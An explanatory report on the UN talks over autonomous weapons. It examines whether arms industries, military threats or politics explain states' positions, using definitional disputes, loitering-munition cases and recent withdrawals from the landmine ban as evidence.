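# How domestic defence industries shape national positions on AI arms control

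## What states are negotiating and what counts as a national position

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations since 2013. The 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, held a five-day Review Conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. They agreed that a group of experts would draw up an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that the experts will then recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

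Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters dispatch in The Jerusalem Post, describes those three as "big arms-producing nations". That overlap is why people ask how far a country's weapons makers shape what its diplomats will accept.

A binding protocol here means a treaty annexed to the CCW that obliges the states that join it. The convention already has five, each on one type of weapon. Guidelines or a political declaration would create no legal duty. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The group, led by Ireland, wanted 25 days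 of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Britain did not back the call.

Other governments had set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Peru asked for a mandate to turn the points of agreement into specific provisions on which systems to prohibit and which to regulate, and acknowledged that states disagreed about the legal form. France could accept negotiations on "a future instrument" but did not specify what kind. Britain asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, without using the word "negotiate". Russia saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction. The United States wanted several more years of expert work, and at the November conference, Jurist reports, it favoured voluntary,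 non-binding norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the talks to warnings from UN human rights investigators in 2010 and 2013 and a call from campaigners in 2012 for a treaty ban. Brazil and France suggested taking the matter to the CCW, whose parties held expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties and to observers. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised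 as the talks went on, and in early September 2026 the group adopted a final report based on it.

### Two hard cases

Many warships carry an automatic gun as a last defence against missiles. A radar finds an incoming object, and a computer determines from its speed and course whether it is a threat. In automatic mode, the gun then fires without a sailor approving each burst, because approval would take too long. The gun is an autonomous weapon system because it selects and engages targets without further human intervention, though few people would call it a killer robot.

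The September report supports the same reading. Before the group adopted it, the chair stated for the record how delegations had understood paragraph 25, which contains the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered wording based on purpose but had not adopted it. The gun's defensive role therefore does not exclude it from the definition. Read literally, the capability test also seems to cover a gun whose crew has left the automatic mode off. That could matter commercially, since a manufacturer may sell autonomy as a mode that the customer switches on.

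The second case is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and attacks by diving into its target. In one version, an operator watches the video feed, chooses a particular vehicle and sends the drone at it, though the drone may steer itself for the last few seconds. In another, the operator marks out an area and loads a description of a target, such as an air-defence radar, and the drone attacks whatever matches. Under the chair's statement, a weapon falls inside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have named only a class of targets and the system determines which members of it to attack. By implication, it falls outside if those people have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a formation they have identified.

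A weapon can fall inside the definition and still be lawful. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, would prohibit systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL, the law that governs conduct in war), for example because they are inherently indiscriminate or because nobody can anticipate and limit their effects. It would set conditions on the use of other systems. The ship's gun would meet those conditions fairly easily, since it fires at missiles, close to one ship, usually at sea. A munition that searches for vehicles over a town would meet them much less easily. The draft also leaves room for excluding certain types of system later, so a government that wants its missile defences excluded altogether can still ask for that in 2027 or 2028.

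### Why one state can stop the rest

CCW parties decide by consensus, without voting, so a text passes unless a party objects. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that any single country can thwart an agreement, which pulls any deal towards a low common denominator.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposed negotiating mandate weakened during the final week of the Review Conference. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. It then became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", before that last phrase was dropped. At about two on Saturday morning, the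 parties were considering a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

The majority gave up something at each step and Russia gave up almost nothing. A state that doesn't need an agreement can wait, while the states that want one have to keep making concessions. The new mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus", so a state content with no agreement can bargain the same way in 2028. It can also exploit procedure, as Russia did when it threw the conference into disarray on its first day by blocking the agenda.

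Consensus rules also make national positions harder to identify. A government that shares Russia's opposition to a treaty can keep quiet while Russia objects, and observers will then record only Russia as a blocker, though other states may have opposed the treaty too.

There is still a serious argument for keeping the rule. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding treaty without the states most able to build and use these weapons would hardly be effective, and South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving them to another forum. Austria, however, warned the same meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve none of the outstanding issues. Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will have to go elsewhere, which would mean a treaty that the main producers could ignore. The case for keeping the rule therefore depends largely on whether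 a treaty changes the behaviour of states that don't join it.

### Four disputes that matter to manufacturers

In September 2025 the chair's draft described a system that can "select and engage a target". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that delegations spent much of a week debating which functions the definition should include, chiefly whether to add "identify". The December draft includes "identify", which narrows the definition because a system must now perform all three functions. Suppose that analysts, or a separate AI program, identify enemy vehicles and put them on a list, and a drone then picks from the list and attacks. The September wording plainly covers the drone, but under the December wording its maker can argue that the identifying happened elsewhere. The drafters partly closed this gap by defining the system as a "functionally integrated combination"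 of weapons and components, so a drone and the software feeding it may count as one system. How much integration is enough remains unclear, and the answer matters most to firms that sell target-recognition software separately from the weapon.

The word "lethal" raises a similar problem. The talks have always concerned *lethal* autonomous weapons systems, so the maker of a missile interceptor or a counter-drone gun could argue that its product destroys machines and kills nobody. The December draft rules out that argument by keeping a system within the definition even if it can be used without killing anyone, for instance to damage objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) would still treat attacks on people and objects differently. In August it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, with the rest restricted to objects that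 are military by nature. That rule would ban a drone that hunts infantry but allow the ship's gun.

The dispute over what human judgement and control require is the one most closely tied to weapon design. The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to secure it. Users should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning in the field. Users should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should destroy or neutralise itself. For engineers, these measures are product requirements, such as a geographic boundary, a timer and a software model that stays fixed during a mission.

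The final report leaves out much of the detail. Human Rights Watch found that it keeps the requirement for human control and judgement but omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. The omission of design and development matters most for industry because firms do that work, and without those words the duties fall more heavily on the armed forces that use the weapon. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement for human authorisation of material changes to targets and missions. The United States listed the review of modified systems among the questions the group had run out of time to address. For a company that updates its target recognition every few weeks, a legal review after each significant change would be a recurring cost and a possible delay.

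Some governments raised commercial concerns openly. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report affects legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or requires anyone to share source code or training data. It added that human control should not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. India asked that any framework not impede legitimate research and development, and warned against stigmatising new technologies. Both statements protect things that firms care about, though neither shows that a firm asked for these protections.

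The question underlying these three disputes is whether existing humanitarian law is enough. Russia holds that it applies fully to weapons with AI, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that autonomous weapons may even reduce harm. The United States wants to clarify how the existing rules apply. According to Jurist, the majority answers that governments did not write the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. In November states again argued over verbs, with one draft limiting the instrument mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law and allowing new rules only "where necessary". The difference matters a great deal to manufacturers. Existing law mostly governs how soldiers use a weapon, so careful use can often make a legally doubtful weapon acceptable, but a new prohibition can end a product line no matter how carefully customers would use the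 weapon.

### Four layers of a position

A state's position has at least four parts: what its government says in meetings, how it votes, what it signs, and what it writes into its own weapons policy. Diplomats tend to speak of these as a single thing.

Statements commit a government the least. A government can praise the chair and still refuse what he proposes, as Turkey did when it joined the consensus and then repeated that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. States vote each autumn in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, where resolutions need only a majority and create no binding rules on weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that the 2025 resolution called on CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". A state can support that and still object in Geneva a year later.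 Signatures commit a government by name to a particular demand. The joint statements calling for negotiations had the support of 42 states in September 2025 and 47 a year later.

The size of the pro-treaty camp depends on what counts as support. In the autumn of 2026, 47 states backed one joint statement and 50 backed the October call. Human Rights Watch counted 76 governments that supported moving to negotiations, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98, including states that were only open to a binding instrument.

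Domestic policy applies directly to soldiers and suppliers, and it can differ from the other layers of a national position. The United States is the clearest case. Since 2023 a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons has required, among other things, that systems undergo checks that rely on human judgement. In September 2026, on the last day of the expert group's talks, American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards deleted from the UN text: that systems operate predictably and reliably, that users take ethical considerations into account, and that a human review the targets an AI system has chosen before a strike. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of a Washington Post investigation, several of the deleted provisions resembled those in the Pentagon's directive. The Post relied on documents and three unnamed sources, but Human Rights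 Watch also says Russia and the United States weakened the text, and Austria complained at the September meeting of fundamental last-minute changes from a few delegations.

One explanation is that Washington accepts a limit it can rewrite but refuses the same limit in a document that others might turn into a treaty. The other is that domestic policy was already changing. In June 2026 President Trump had ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published the new version. The diplomats may have been negotiating on the basis of that version. Both explanations fit the evidence. The first implies that the United States objects to being bound, and the second that it no longer wants the safeguards.

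Blanchard and Goussac confidentially interviewed officials from every UN regional group and found a wider version of this gap. Governments weigh the scope and timing of an obligation and their domestic circumstances, among other things, but they say little of this in the conference, so the debate can wrongly look like a simple choice for or against a treaty. Industry's influence is likely to be greater in domestic decisions about requirements and contracts than in speeches in Geneva.

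### Who makes and buys the weapons

Defence firms have quite different interests in these disputes. Some, such as Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries in Israel, Rostec in Russia or Norinco in China, belong to the governments that negotiate. These companies have little need to lobby in public, so their influence is hard to see from outside, and their export income can count directly as a state interest.

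Large private exporters, such as Lockheed Martin in the United States, BAE Systems in Britain and Hanwha in South Korea, sell missiles, air defences and guns that stay in service for decades, and many of these weapons already have automatic functions. These companies stand to lose or gain most from how autonomous weapons are defined and from any limit on transfers. They also depend on export licences, which gives them reason to stay on good terms with the ministries whose diplomats do the negotiating. Some exporters are partly state-owned, such as Kongsberg, a listed company that exports missiles and is half owned by the Norwegian state.

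Venture-funded startups, such as Anduril in the United States and Helsing in Germany, are newer to the market, and their main selling point is software that lets a drone or group of drones operate with little supervision. Investors have paid for growth that depends on future contracts. Rules on changing a system after its legal review would probably burden these startups more than they would a maker of naval guns, because the startups improve their products through frequent software changes.

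Ministries of defence buy the weapons, write the requirements and pay for much of the development. They can make human approval of each strike a condition of purchase, or ask for a weapon that works when the radio link fails. A firm's views on regulation may therefore reflect its customer's. A ministry that has ordered a munition that finds its own targets has a reason to resist a ban on it, whether or not the manufacturer raises the subject.

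## The view that arms industries hold states back

Liu and Harjani (2026) wrote in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that geopolitical tensions and defence industry interests were keeping states apart in the Geneva talks. Both work at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, which sends observers to the expert group, and they wrote just after its March 2026 session. They said that industry's interests "are evident even if the companies themselves do not participate". They saw an "obvious dividing line in the room" between states with extensive defence industries, which earn considerable income from exports, and states that are "mere consumers". In their account, the exporting states raised industry's interests indirectly, by suggesting that the group's work could hamper innovation and access to technology.

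Campaigners make the charge more bluntly. In Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025), Laura Varella of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) argued that "companies want to make profit out of their development" while governments want the weapons because they believe they are in an arms race. She pointed to Anduril's plan for a billion-dollar factory that could eventually produce tens of thousands of autonomous systems and weapons a year. She also named Russia, Israel, India, Australia, South Korea and the United States as the "heavily militarised states" that had blocked negotiations. Her list only partly matches the line Liu and Harjani drew, since India and Australia buy far more weapons abroad than they sell.

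The two camps disagree about the remedy. In its contribution to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a collection of views from governments and other groups, WILPF asked banks and pension funds not to invest in these weapons and engineers not to work on them. That makes sense if profit drives the process. Liu and Harjani think trying to remove the economic interest is unrealistic, and would settle for diplomats acknowledging it.

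The underlying idea is much older than these weapons. In his 1961 farewell address, President Eisenhower warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" by the "military-industrial complex". Gordon Adams's *The Iron Triangle* (1981) described how American contractors, the Pentagon and members of Congress came to share interests through contracts, advisory committees and the movement of staff. Both were concerned mainly with budgets and contracts. Explaining a treaty position in the same way requires showing how a company's interests come to affect the instructions given to diplomats.

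### From the factory to the diplomat's instructions

Exports are the most obvious way an arms industry might hold a state back. Foreign orders spread the cost of developing a weapon, which lowers the price for the exporting state's own forces, and keep factory workers employed between domestic contracts. A treaty threatens these benefits mainly by restricting transfers. Pakistan's proposed protocol, for example, would forbid states to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer the systems it prohibits, so an exporter that joined could no longer sell them, even to states that had not joined. If export income drives a government's position, one would expect it to resist bans on production and transfer more than bans on use, and to harden its stance as foreign orders grow.

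The 2024 submissions give little sign that arms industries hold states back. In the versions the United Nations printed, Russia, Israel, Britain, South Korea and the United States argue about definitions, human control and existing law, and none mentions arms exports. The Secretary-General's summary does record a view that there must be no undue restrictions on transferring the technology, but does not name the state that held it. Governments may care about sales and prefer not to mention them in a document about the laws of war.

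Industry can also influence a state's position when the state is its owner or main customer. A ministry that has written a requirement and paid for development wants the weapon, and a government that owns the manufacturer also wants the income. If these interests shape diplomacy, diplomats should begin objecting to a limit after their ministry has ordered a weapon it would cover, and the exemptions they request should match weapons in service or on order. The American submission comes close to the second pattern. It cites the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, along with missiles that lock on to a target after launch, as weapons that have selected and engaged targets for decades without legal controversy. American firms make and export both systems, but American forces also depend on them, so a government with no interest in sales could have written the same sentence.

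Governments can also put pressure on the firms that supply them. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, recounts how the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic, a few weeks before the March session, to change terms that barred the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons operating without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk". Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's contract reportedly bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

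The OpenAI clause is only as strict as the rules behind it, so if the United States accepted a treaty that required human control, the clause would cover more uses without anyone renegotiating the contract. At the March session the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella reasonably treats the dispute with Anthropic as context for that refusal, but the dispute shows a government resisting limits that one of its suppliers wanted to keep.

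Technical advice is harder to trace. Officials who have to decide whether a weapon is "predictable" or "explainable" often need an engineer's help, and the engineers who know the product best work for the manufacturer. This influence would show up as company staff on delegations and advisory boards, or as company wording in government papers, but it leaves little mark on UN records. When the Secretary-General asked for views in 2024, he invited industry as well as campaigners. The published annex contains a paper from the ICRC and 28 contributions listed under civil society, none of them from a weapons maker. The firms may not have thought the exercise worth their time, or they may have had better ways of reaching their governments.

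Staff who move between ministries and companies may carry a shared outlook with them, even without any exchange of favours. Career records would show these moves, but linking them to arms control is harder, because the people who move are often officers and procurement officials, while foreign ministries usually conduct the negotiations. The link would require the defence ministry to have the last word, and evidence of that would be a foreign ministry that favours negotiation but loses the argument at home. In Britain, a defence minister answered a question in October 2024 about whether ministers supported a treaty, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for one. This is a small hint that the defence ministry handles the subject there.

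The last route is the wish to keep future products legal. A company that has spent money on research wants to be able to sell the results, and its government may want to be able to buy them. Such a government would object to rules for weapons that nobody has built yet, and these objections are the clearest trace of industry interests in the submissions. Russia and the United States both took positions that a weapons company could support. Russia called even "rules of conduct" premature and insisted that no definition should limit technological progress. The United States predicted that, as engineers improve autonomous functions, those functions would be more appropriate than manual control in more situations.

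### How an interest shows without a lobbyist

If Liu and Harjani are right, industry's influence should show in the words diplomats use, such as "innovation", the word the pair noticed, even when those diplomats may never have met a company representative. Besides Russia's objection, the Secretary-General's summary records the view that prohibitions should not be seen as a way to hinder technological innovation or obstruct legitimate defence uses. Agreed text also protects commercial secrecy. In 2023 the expert group encouraged states to share good practice on the legal review of new weapons, while bearing in mind "commercial restrictions on proprietary information", a passage India quoted approvingly the following year. Because the group works by consensus, states that only buy weapons also accepted this wording, so it is poor evidence of a divide between buyers and sellers.

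The phrase "access to technology" is awkward evidence for the argument, because a state that makes its own weapons has less to fear from losing access than one that imports them. Argentina, which co-sponsored a draft binding protocol, called technology transfer essential, though it meant help with assessing new weapons. An exporter could still use the phrase, since it needs foreign components and customers who are free to buy, but it could equally come from a buyer worried that a treaty would work like an export-control club. Liu and Harjani don't say which states used it.

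Narrow definitions are stronger evidence, because each exclusion benefits identifiable products. Several states told the Secretary-General that certain automatic air and missile defences should not count as lethal autonomous weapons because they are defensive and their algorithms are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. The second reason would favour established manufacturers. An older interceptor that follows fixed rules about speed and course would be exempt, while a startup's drone that recognises vehicles with a trained neural network, and so works with probabilities, might not be. Yet buyers may want exemptions as much as sellers do. The Philippines, which wants a treaty, also asked for missile defences to be kept separate so that states could benefit from their protection.

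Preferring guidelines to a treaty is another possible sign of industry influence, but a weak one unless it comes with other evidence, such as an exemption that fits a national product. Guidelines leave every product legal, and a large firm that already tests its weapons thoroughly may find them easy to meet. Britain proposed an authoritative statement on how humanitarian law applies, together with best practice, and the United States promoted a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Seven states, including Japan, Poland and Australia, put forward joint draft articles that start from existing law. There are also respectable reasons for this approach that are unrelated to industry. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, some policymakers see non-binding outcomes as steps in a longer process that can influence behaviour now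 and prepare the ground for law later.

### One munition under several definitions

In August 2026 the ICRC called the definition in the expert group's draft the foundation for all the provisions that follow, and asked states not to narrow it. The definition's scope also matters commercially.

Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harpy, a loitering munition for destroying air defence radars. Its crew programs a search area and launches it. The drone circles the area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library, and dives into a transmitter that matches, without anyone approving that particular target. Israel has exported the Harpy since the 1990s to buyers including China, India and South Korea.

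Ireland uses the ICRC's working definition, which covers weapons designed to choose and attack targets on their own once activated. The Harpy fits this definition because its crew chose an area and a type of radar, and the drone then chose which radar to attack. LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that American forces used against Iran in February 2026, would fall outside it if the crew had entered the target before launch. Liu and Harjani describe LUCAS as navigating autonomously towards a target, which does not require it to choose the target.

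Whether the Harpy would stay legal depends on the rules attached to the definition, and Pakistan's proposal, which uses nearly the same words, is detailed enough to try out:

- Pakistan would ban systems that decide on force without human control and whose decisions a user cannot understand, predict and explain. The manufacturer could reply that matching a signal to a library is easy to explain. It would have more trouble with "predict", since nobody knows in advance which radar operator will switch on.
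- For systems that escape the ban, Pakistan would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature and limit the number of engagements. An air defence radar qualifies, and a drone that blows itself up attacks only once.
- A human user would also have to be able to intervene and deactivate the system at every stage of use. This is the expensive condition. The original Harpy finishes its mission without an operator, which is part of what customers pay for, because an enemy cannot jam a radio link that the weapon doesn't need.

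To comply, the manufacturer would have to add a link and sell a somewhat different weapon. Its later Harop is already a candidate, because it lets an operator watch a video feed and choose the target. In that mode it would probably satisfy Pakistan's condition, although it can also home in on radar signals by itself. A broad definition with these rules would therefore push the company from one of its products towards another, and a competitor without a similar weapon would suffer more.

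Russia's definition, by contrast, covers "fully autonomous uncrewed technical weapons, other than ammunition" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. The Harpy falls outside it on both counts. It destroys itself in the attack, so its maker can call it ammunition, and a crew programs and launches it, so an operator is involved. LUCAS falls outside the definition for the same reasons, as does the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that Russia's army has used heavily in Ukraine. None of the treaty's prohibitions or conditions would then apply to these weapons. The ammunition exemption matches a class of weapon that Russian firms make and Russian soldiers need, and nothing in the submission indicates whether industry or military need mattered more to the drafters.

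In 2024 Britain wrote that it had no intention of developing "fully autonomous" weapons, which it described as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. A Harpy drone would fall outside that description if a trained crew sent it into a suitable area under a commander who answered for the result, but it might fall inside if the crew were careless. This rule suits manufacturers well because it makes legality depend on the customer's conduct rather than the product's design.

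Smaller changes of wording can also decide whether a definition covers the Harpy. Liu and Harjani report that in March 2026 the states that wanted "lethal" in the definition were pressing to limit the word to effects on humans. The Harpy's target is a machine, so its maker could have argued that the drone was not lethal, though opponents could have pointed to the crew beside the radar. The disagreement over "identify" is less useful to a company. In a 2025 RSIS commentary, Liu explains that some states took the word to cover everything from finding a new target to matching it with the intended one, while others meant only classifying a target as the intended one. The Harpy does both, so to argue that it does not identify targets, its maker would have to claim that the people who loaded the signal library had done so in advance.

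### What an observer in the room can establish

The main objection to the RSIS argument is that it rests on an impression. Liu and Harjani devote one short paragraph to industry in a commentary of a few pages. They name no exporting state, quote no delegate, and do not make the obvious check of comparing positions with export figures. Varella reports that informal consultations were held without civil society on two evenings of the March session, so outside observers such as Liu and Harjani probably missed some of the bargaining.

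The divide is also hard to interpret because the exporting states are often the ones with the strongest armies, the most active wars or the closest ties to Washington. CIVICUS Lens, in *Killer robots*, describes the states that persistently block progress as "major military powers", naming India, Israel, Russia and the United States. An observer in the same room who looked for military power instead of exports would also have found a dividing line.

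Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that the expert group takes no votes, so people who watched which delegations proposed which words have evidence that a voting table lacks. The claim is also modest, since Liu and Harjani list geopolitics first and treat industry as sustaining disagreement, which leaves open that neither factor is decisive alone.

Events later in the year suggest a more precise version of this view. Shortly before the final session, Liu (2026) noted in *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* that observers doubted the group would agree on a set of elements. The group did agree, but the agreed text no longer referred to design and development. If industry interests were at work, they affected the content of the agreement but did not prevent it. That fits the submissions, where the clearest traces of industry interests relate to particular products and clauses.

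The argument is weaker where it separates exporters from buyers. Article 36 reported that France and Germany, both large exporters, joined the September 2025 statement in favour of negotiations, while Varella counts Australia and India, both buyers, among the blockers. A fair test needs more cases like these, where a state sells many weapons but faces little danger, or sells few but faces great danger.

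## The view that threats and military need decide, and industry follows

Governments that resist limits on autonomous weapons usually say that they may need the weapons. Creutz (2026) largely accepts this explanation for the great powers in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA). These states want to avoid restrictions while they compete with one another, and innovation, military advantage and great-power status seem to matter most to them. On this view, arms companies prosper in the states that resist a treaty because the threats those states face lead them both to build up arms industries and to oppose limits.

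The United States fits this account well. Creutz links its emphasis on military innovation to competition with China, and cites experts who think China is developing autonomous weapons four or five times faster. Even if they are wrong, an official who believes them will see a limit as a handicap. China says it would accept a treaty when "conditions are mature". In the meantime, it displayed a robot dog carrying a machine gun in 2024, and in December 2025 it flew Jiutian, a large drone designed to release a swarm of smaller ones.

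Russia fits this view less well, because Creutz stresses its wish for an equal seat in the talks and a world with several centres of power, which is more a concern about status than a fear of attack. The paper also doesn't test its explanation against an industrial one, and "innovation" could be an army's interest or a company's.

Delegations can explain their votes at the UN, and these explanations rely heavily on defence needs. In November 2024, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) praised the Geneva expert group for balancing humanitarian concerns with "the legitimate defense interests of countries". A year later, India voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons but asked for a balance between "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives", according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's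 Explanation of Vote* (2025).

These phrases are weak evidence of motive, but India's remarks on landmines in the same statement are more informative. India said it would find it easier to give up anti-personnel mines if another technology could do the same defensive job at a reasonable cost, and it pointed to the needs of states "with long borders". This is the reasoning one would expect from a government that put military need first.

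### The problem of a common cause

The threat view holds that danger shapes both a state's arms industry and its position on treaties, so the two can be correlated without the industry causing the position. Similarly, towns with many snowploughs tend to have many broken hips because snow brings out the ploughs and makes people fall. A town that sold its ploughs would not have fewer fractures. The argument has three premises.

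A threat raises demand for autonomous weapons. A weapon that works without a radio link is more useful to an army that expects a strong neighbour to jam its signals than to one that mostly sends peacekeepers abroad. Creutz lists other advantages that developers claim, including speed, fewer soldiers killed and less need for manpower. Creutz also describes the war in Ukraine as a testing laboratory in which human oversight of some weapons is already decreasing.

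Another argument for this view is that military demand creates firms. A defence ministry that sees a threat often places its orders at home, because foreign suppliers may stop delivering in a war. Firms then tend to export a weapon once it has a record of use. A country's arms exports today may therefore partly reflect the danger it faced some years ago.

The last premise is that the threat also determines a state's diplomatic position. A foreign ministry that fears an attack will not want to give up a weapon that the likely attacker will keep.

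If all three hold, states with large arms industries will oppose a treaty more often even if no company has ever influenced a diplomat. Comparing exports with votes therefore can't show whether industry matters. Cases where the order of events is clear are better evidence.

This view still allows industry an influence of its own in one case, when companies created in response to a threat go on defending their market after the danger has passed. Creutz warns that armed forces will find it difficult to remove autonomous weapons once they have built them into their structures. Suppliers will probably be difficult to remove as well.

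### Five states leave the landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Five countries that border Russia have recently left it.

In November 2024 a Finnish military commander's remarks started a debate about bringing landmines back, according to an AFP report on Space War. Estonia's prime minister said his country was "following the Finnish lead". In March 2025 ministers from Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*), and Finland's prime minister did the same in April. Finland's parliament approved the exit by 157 votes to 18, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*. All five governments gave the UN six months' notice between 27 June and 20 August. The Baltic exits took effect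 in December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

In its notice, Finland cites the need to be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare" (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025). Poland's notice is blunter. Poland condemns Russia and Belarus and, fearing that rivals will ignore a ban, warns that hostile actors may exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint" (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025).

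Stubb acknowledged in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* that Finland faced no immediate military threat, but he cited its long border with Russia and the way Russia wages war. The convention's exit rule gives a government reason to leave before a war starts. If a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, it stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the convention, and the other parties replied that the convention does not allow suspension. The CCW has a similar rule with a year's notice. A government that might want autonomous weapons in a future war therefore has a reason never to join a protocol that bans them.

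Manufacturers appear late in accounts of Finland's exit from the landmine ban treaty. Finland reported to the OSCE (2024), the European security organisation, that it had made no anti-personnel mines since 1981 and had destroyed the production lines, so no Finnish company had a mine business to protect. After the exit, the defence minister said that talks with industry about production would begin soon, according to Ukrinform's *Finland plans to produce anti-personnel mines*. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) mentions production plans in Finland and Lithuania as early as July 2025, but both governments had already decided to leave by then.

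*Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (The Moscow Times, October 2026) reported, citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle, that Finland planned to buy a million anti-personnel mines for about 100 million euros. An army engineer had already told AFP, in another report on Space War, that the mines should be Finnish because a domestic maker could keep supplying them in wartime.

Poland is a less clear case because it already had a mine maker. The state-owned company Belma makes anti-tank mines, which the convention doesn't cover, and the government planned to raise that output 25-fold (Torre News, *Poland to produce landmines, abandoning treaty*). In December 2025 a deputy defence minister told Reuters that Poland would make anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War and might export them to Ukraine (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish 2026, *Poland can mine border within 48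 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*). Because the state owns Belma, the lack of any public request from the company is weak evidence that it made none. Still, the export comment came months after Poland had given notice that it was leaving the convention.

The Finnish case shows that a government can abandon a weapons treaty when it has no industry to protect, but it is a weaker guide to autonomous weapons. Mines are cheap and simple, and Finland's order is worth about 100 million euros. Companies that develop autonomous drones have far more money at stake and far more reason to lobby.

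### Fewer recruits, and the lessons of Ukraine

In *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, published by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) in November 2026, Anna Savolainen attributes Finland's change of mind to political shifts in the United States and Finland, Finland's demography and economy, and above all a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics after the experience of Ukraine. Her summary of the causes does not mention pressure from manufacturers.

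Demography matters to Finland because it relies on conscripts and reservists to defend a border of more than 1,300 kilometres, and its number of young people is falling. Minefields let fewer soldiers hold the same ground, and armed drones could do the same. South Korea's army has the same problem on a larger scale. The need for such weapons would outlast the war in Ukraine, because a country cannot quickly increase its number of young adults. But birth rates are low across Europe, including in Austria, one of the strongest supporters of a treaty, so a shortage of recruits cannot by itself explain which countries resist one.

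The lessons of Ukraine only partly support this view. Armies have learned that jamming defeats many remotely controlled drones, which is a reason to want autonomy. But Finland's defence minister also concluded that drones have not replaced traditional weapons and that infantry still matters. That is an argument for mines, but little evidence on whether Finland needs machines that choose their own targets.

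### Allies and changes of government

A variant of the threat view puts more weight on politics. Governments may adopt the position of an ally or of whichever party is in office.

The United States voted for the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against it in 2025, after a change of president. American landmine policy changed in the same way. Abramson reports that on 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the Biden administration's restrictions and allowed commanders to use some of the banned mines without geographic limits. American companies had made no new mines in the meantime.

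India moved in the opposite direction. It opposed the resolution in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, then abstained in 2024 and voted in favour in 2025. It thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns, so some of the change was in the resolution's wording rather than in India's position.
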